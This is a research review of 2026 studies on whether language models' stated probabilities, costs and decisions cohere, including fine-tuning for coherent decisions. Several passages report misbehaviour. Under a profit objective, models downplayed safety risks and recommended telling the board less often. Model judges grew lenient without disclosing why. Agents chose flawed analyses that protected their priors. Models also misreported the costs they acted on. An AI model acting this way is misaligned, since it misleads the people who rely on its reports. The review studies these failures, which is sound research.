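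They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and Llama 4 Scout (17 billion). The models had to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer, in tasks about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions about the outcome by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. (The second and third figures are too uncertain to exclude zero.)

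Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. But the reduction in the pump example is only about 7%, even though the decisions there separate pumps with a 25% risk from pumps with a 6% risk. So even when the average error is small, the difference can matter to someone whose decision threshold lies between those two risks. The models did better on the second test. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

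An agent can also act on its probabilities without those probabilities being coherent. The pump alarm sounds in 11.6% of periods, so an agent that gives a fault a probability of 0.155 after an alarm and 0.002 after silence should give it 0.02 beforehand, which is the average of the two weighted by how often each case occurs. The models often broke this rule when Yamin and colleagues asked them for the corresponding probabilities about patients, and those that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

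*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number per case could explain how a model responds to 16 prompts about that case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a scale, and 13 for a decision. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. The cases concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

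If z is the inferred belief, their statistical model of a yes-or-no decision is

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

where β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when z equals 1/(1 + exp(α/β)), which is its actual decision threshold for that prompt.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. They inferred z from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict its answers to the rest. They measured the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, predictions from the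 numerical probability alone achieved more than 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other answers combined.

A model can have high concordance without following instructions. A model that shut the pump down whenever its credence was above 0.3 would be perfectly predictable, even if its user had set the threshold at 0.05. Smolin and Wilder therefore posed the same choice in three ways: as a threshold of 5%, as a missed event that is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins 19 points or loses 1. GPT-5.6 Terra's actual thresholds were close to the instructed ones. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on the wording. Models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was posed as a bet, which could be a form of risk aversion.

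A model's belief can also change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers about a given case. This variation may account for some of the failures on the first test. If the probability comes from one conversation and the decision from another, each is a noisy reading of what the model can infer from the evidence, so the decision will add information to the probability even if the model withholds nothing.

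### Recovering a model's costs from its choices

If a model states a probability for each case, an observer can estimate the costs it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the same four models and medical tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. As with the pump, a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed disease costs c_FN, while deferring costs c_defer whether or not the disease is present. If these costs are 1, 20 and 0.5, for example, an agent should defer whenever its credence in disease is between 0.025 and 0.5. The researchers assumed that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected loss) and found the three costs that best fit the model's decisions. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

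They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best action under different sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
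| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. Even so, GPT-5's decisions with minimal reasoning matched its own description less than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance with three possible actions. The models generally exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm.

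The last column is harder to reconcile with a separation of beliefs and utilities. Adding a model's own stated probability to the prompt gives it no new evidence, so an agent already using this belief would make the same decisions. Instead, the models deferred less, as if deferring now had a lower utility. Adding the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues' predictions of how much it would help had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits when they assumed that the model's utilities stayed the same, and 0.75 when they allowed for the change.

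When models were told which costs to use, their implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped short of the target, some overshot it and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, and DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found that capable models adjust their emergency triage recommendations to the stated costs of missed emergencies and needless escalation. The two results are compatible, because a model can adjust in the right direction and still apply the wrong threshold.

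Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't change a model's choices, but with some models it does. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that this scaling changed the rate of cooperation by up to 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Grok. Cooperation rates often changed in opposite directions across the five models tested. People in experiments respond only modestly even when the stakes are real money, so the models can't simply be reproducing a human reaction to high stakes.

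### How payoffs shift stated beliefs

Inferring an agent's utilities from its choices requires that its beliefs stay the same when the utilities change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using six small open models: three versions of Gemma 4 (5.1, 8 and 12 billion parameters) and three of Qwen3.5 (2, 4 and 9 billion).

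One experiment uses ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, each described in prose. One case is a 27-year-old student who has failed all nine courses taken so far. The model first estimates, from the description alone, how likely the student is to drop out. It does this five times, and the average is its reference belief, p_E. In a new conversation, the model gets the same description with a decision about whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support has the lower expected cost when the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or 0.091. The model must report a probability, p′, along with its decision.

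The researchers used five pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and described each decision in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or giving up a certain payment. With 200 cases and two repetitions, this makes 16,000 decision prompts for each method of prompting. They measured two kinds of error:

- Belief distortion error is the average of |p′ − p_E|, which is how far the stated probability moves once the payoffs appear.
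- Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that differ from the best action under p′, the probability the model has just stated.

Random variation would make the first measure positive even in a model that ignored the payoffs. The expected size of this noise is

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_C is the spread of the probabilities a model states when it decides and σ_A is the spread of its single estimates from the evidence alone. The excess distortion is √(error² − floor²), or zero if the floor is higher than the error. An error of 0.20 with a floor of 0.12 therefore gives an excess of 0.16.

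When the models had to answer without reasoning first, their excess distortion was between 0.16 and 0.24. A shift of 0.16 would take the pump agent's credence from 0.155 to zero or to 0.315. If a needless shutdown had a loss of 2 and a missed fault a loss of 10, the threshold for shutting down would be 0.167, so the upward shift would change the decision. The second measure would not detect this, because shutting down is correct for an agent with a credence of 0.315. The first measure would detect the shift but not its direction, so it can't show whether high stakes made the models cautious or wishful.

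The models also often failed to act on these shifted beliefs. Between a quarter and a half of each model's direct decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, and a coin toss would contradict it half the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models. The other three models still contradicted themselves in 15–50% of decisions, even with a worked example in the prompt. Reasoning and worked examples had less effect on the beliefs, which still shifted by 0.10 to 0.27 beyond noise.

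### Training models to decide coherently

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of coherent decisions, each pairing the model's own reference belief with the best action under that belief. They never used the real outcomes as targets, so a model with inaccurate beliefs would learn to act consistently with those beliefs. Some versions learned to give a short direct answer and others to write out the calculation first.

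Training on direct answers reduced both errors for every model. The researchers kept five of the 20 datasets and some of the eight descriptions out of the training data to test what the models had learned. The ability to apply costs carried over well to new subjects, where five of the six models had error rates within three percentage points of their rates on familiar ones. It carried over less well to new descriptions. When training excluded a whole class of payoffs, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the model's stated belief.

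The pattern was reversed for keeping beliefs stable. Training cut the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12. New descriptions of the payoffs added at most 0.02, but new subjects doubled or tripled the distortion.

Training on written calculations produced the most coherent decisions overall. Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar descriptions. But with a new class of payoffs, Gemma 8B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had before training, when the researchers simply asked them to reason. These models seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of payoff rather than a general rule for minimizing expected loss.

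A coherent agent should also notice when it can't work out the threshold. In half of a further set of prompts, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. In these cases, the model had to give a probability, identify what was missing and make no decision. Before training, when models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of cases. Training on direct answers raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the others.

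The same training made the models worse at handling cases where both costs were present, with errors in 12–27% of them. The researchers therefore built a routed system from two trained versions of each model. The first version checks whether both costs are present. If one is missing, it names the missing cost and stops. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second version, which specializes in complete decisions. For five of the six models, this system was right from start to finish in 88–99% of cases, compared with 78–94% for a single model trained on direct answers. On the smallest Gemma, it did slightly worse than the single model.

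Rewarding a model for good decisions doesn't necessarily teach it to state good beliefs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used problems with a known correct posterior p*, which let them split the loss from a bad decision into two parts. Let L(a) be the expected loss of an action under p*, â the action the model takes, a_r the best action under its reported belief, and a* the best action under p*. Then

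L(â) − L(a*) = [L(a_r) − L(a*)] + [L(â) − L(a_r)]

The first bracket is the loss due to the reported belief, and the second is the loss from not acting on that belief. Suppose the correct credence in a pump fault is 0.155, a missed fault carries a loss of 20 and a needless shutdown carries a loss of 1. A model that reports 0.03 but shuts the pump down anyway has a belief loss of 2.26 and a second term of −2.26. Shutting down is the right decision, but anyone who relied on the model's report would leave the pump running.

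Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. Rewarding accurate beliefs improved the beliefs but didn't always improve decisions as much. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the reported beliefs nearly as inaccurate as before, and much of the benefit vanished when the model had to state a probability before choosing. The model may have learned to go directly from evidence to action. Splitting the training examples between the two rewards improved both beliefs and decisions, whether or not the model stated its belief first, and the gains extended to costs that had not appeared in training.

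### A profit objective and the severity of a risk

These experiments stated costs as explicit numbers, but companies usually give a model a general objective. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) gave eight models the role of a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each trial presented one of three documents, each containing an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from an internal expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that this was still below the company's threshold for telling the board.

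Some prompts gave no objective. Others made profitability the primary objective, with a warning against both needless escalation and missed risks. A third version added the costs of each mistake. Each combination was repeated 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. The profit objective reduced the share of trials in which models recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%, or to 66.0% when the prompt also listed the costs. The share of judgments in which models dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, or by 5.4 with the costs listed.

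The effect varied widely between models. The profit objective raised the share of dismissive judgments by 20.7 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek-R1. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. In a small follow-up with ten trials per combination, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3.

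An agent with different goals should sometimes make different decisions, so a change in recommendations is not evidence of a distorted belief. For this reason, So emphasizes the severity ratings, which also fell. Models with no objective almost never rated a risk as "low" (0.3% of ratings), but models with the profit objective sometimes did. In So's view, a change of decision threshold alone would not have affected these ratings, and the objective altered how the models perceived the facts.

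This depends on what a severity rating measures. If it reflects how bad a risk is overall, it combines a probability with a loss. A pump fault with a probability of 0.155 and a loss of 20 has an expected loss of 3.10. If the agent's objective counts only the company's losses, and a missed fault costs the company 5, the expected loss falls to 0.78. The rating may fall with it, although the agent's credence is still 0.155. The question didn't distinguish harm to people from harm to the business, as So acknowledges. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of trials, with or without the objective, but the share that used financial arguments to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1% with the objective. That fits a change in values at least as well as a change in belief. Asking for the probability of a serious injury in the next quarter, with and without the profit objective,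 would help distinguish the two.

Whatever the cause, the ratings could mislead a company's board. A director who reads "low severity" can't tell whether the rating reflects a low estimated probability of an accident or a low estimate of its harm to profits. The director may want to check the evidence in the first case and reject the model's priorities in the second.

So also found that an equally forceful safety objective changed the models' judgments by only 0.6 points, and took this as a sign that the models were not simply following instructions. But every prompt already included a company policy of telling the board about worrying safety trends, so the safety objective may have added little.

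A similar ambiguity affects *Context Over Content* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers. Adding one sentence about the consequences of the verdict made the judges more lenient towards the same 1,520 answers, and their written reasoning did not mention that sentence. The judges may have come to believe the answers were better, or they may have lowered their standard for a pass.

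### Priors or motives

An agent may be rational to change its belief when a problem is described differently, because the new description can make different prior knowledge relevant. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tried to distinguish this from motivated reasoning. Four agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, analysed synthetic data about medicine, elections and military conflicts in 1,800 runs. The numbers stayed the same when the description changed. In one medical dataset, the agent had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and the exposure was described as alcohol, a Covid-19 vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X".

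Yang had first asked the agents to compare such claims in pairs. All four ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of the cancer and the vaccine as the least likely. Their conclusions from the data and their estimates of the effect's size generally followed the same order. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception because its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the description in the medical and military tasks.

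An agent with a strong prior should reach different conclusions from the same data than an agent without one, so Yang looked at how the agents reached their conclusions. In the main medical dataset, the exposure raised the odds of cancer by a factor of about 1.8. A correct analysis showed this effect, but mistakenly adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure made it look smaller. Yang also built a dataset in which the exposure was harmless but the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer.

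| Agent | Harmful, "alcohol" | Harmful, "vaccine" | Harmless, "alcohol" | Harmless, "vaccine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often with whichever description let the mistake support what they already thought. If they had made it because they believed that medical visits play a different causal role for vaccines than for alcohol, they should have made it more often with vaccines in both datasets. Claude Opus made it mainly with the vaccine in the first dataset and never in the second, so its final choices fit the same pattern as Gemini's and GLM's but don't show a full reversal.

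Yang's other evidence is that the agents kept searching for longer after an unwelcome result. When the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus ran an average of 1.08 further commands after the correct analysis if the data were about alcohol, and 4.48 if they were about a vaccine. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a Bayesian has good reason to check surprising results. Suppose an analysis gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and the prior probability of harm is 0.9 for alcohol and 0.02 for the vaccine. A result showing harm then has a 0.6% chance of being wrong for alcohol and a 72% chance for the vaccine. That justifies extra checks for the vaccine, but it doesn't justify adopting a worse method because its answer is more plausible.

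Yang uses "motivated" narrowly, to mean protecting a prior belief, and nobody gave the agents a reason to want any particular conclusion. Because a false alarm would do so much harm, an agent might also demand more evidence before asserting that a vaccine causes cancer. That could explain a reluctance to answer "yes", but it would not justify a lower estimate of the effect.

Clearer instructions reduced the problem. When the description called the harmful exposure a "vaccine", GLM-5.2 correctly concluded that it was harmful in only 12% of runs. The share rose to 28% when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when it also specified which measurements came after the exposure. When the description said "alcohol" instead, the model reached the right conclusion in every run.

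Language models do not seem to share the motives that psychologists study in people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people moved towards their own party's position on an energy law after learning that they would have to justify their party affiliation. The models showed no consistent human-like pattern, although a few correlations with the human results were moderate. Many models declined to answer so often that only three, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, gave enough responses in all four studies.

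The main replications gave the models no political identity, so they had no party loyalty for a reminder to affect. The absence of a human pattern therefore doesn't conflict with Yang's results, which concern beliefs the agents already had. The models were also older or smaller than Yang's and answered survey questions instead of choosing how to analyse data.

### Why small and frontier models give different results

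Small models contradict themselves in up to half of their decisions, while a single inferred belief predicts most of a frontier model's decisions. Part of this gap comes from differences in the measures. Concordance measures only whether a model is more willing to act when its belief is stronger, while belief-conditional decision error measures whether it acts on the correct side of a threshold. A model that always used a threshold of 0.3 could score perfectly on concordance and badly on belief-conditional decision error.

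Whether a model reasons before answering explains much of the remaining difference in results. Small models did worst when they answered directly, and much larger models also show weaknesses when they do so. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors on simple problems where it had to estimate a frequency and apply a pair of costs. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with high reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its stated belief. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the best action only 87–90% of the time.

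Even when the small models reasoned, only the larger ones applied the costs well. When Sun and colleagues made the evidence more complicated, the strongest models began to lose utility too, but mainly because their beliefs were inaccurate rather than because they misapplied the costs.

The frontier results also come largely from tasks that state the costs and ask for one decision. Yang's agents had to choose their own methods, and prior beliefs influenced all four agents, though they influenced GPT-5.6 Sol mainly in the election task. GPT-5.6 Sol often settled on an analytical rule and kept to it whether or not the results agreed with its prior, so a capable agent that is free to choose its methods does not necessarily choose them for the answers they give.
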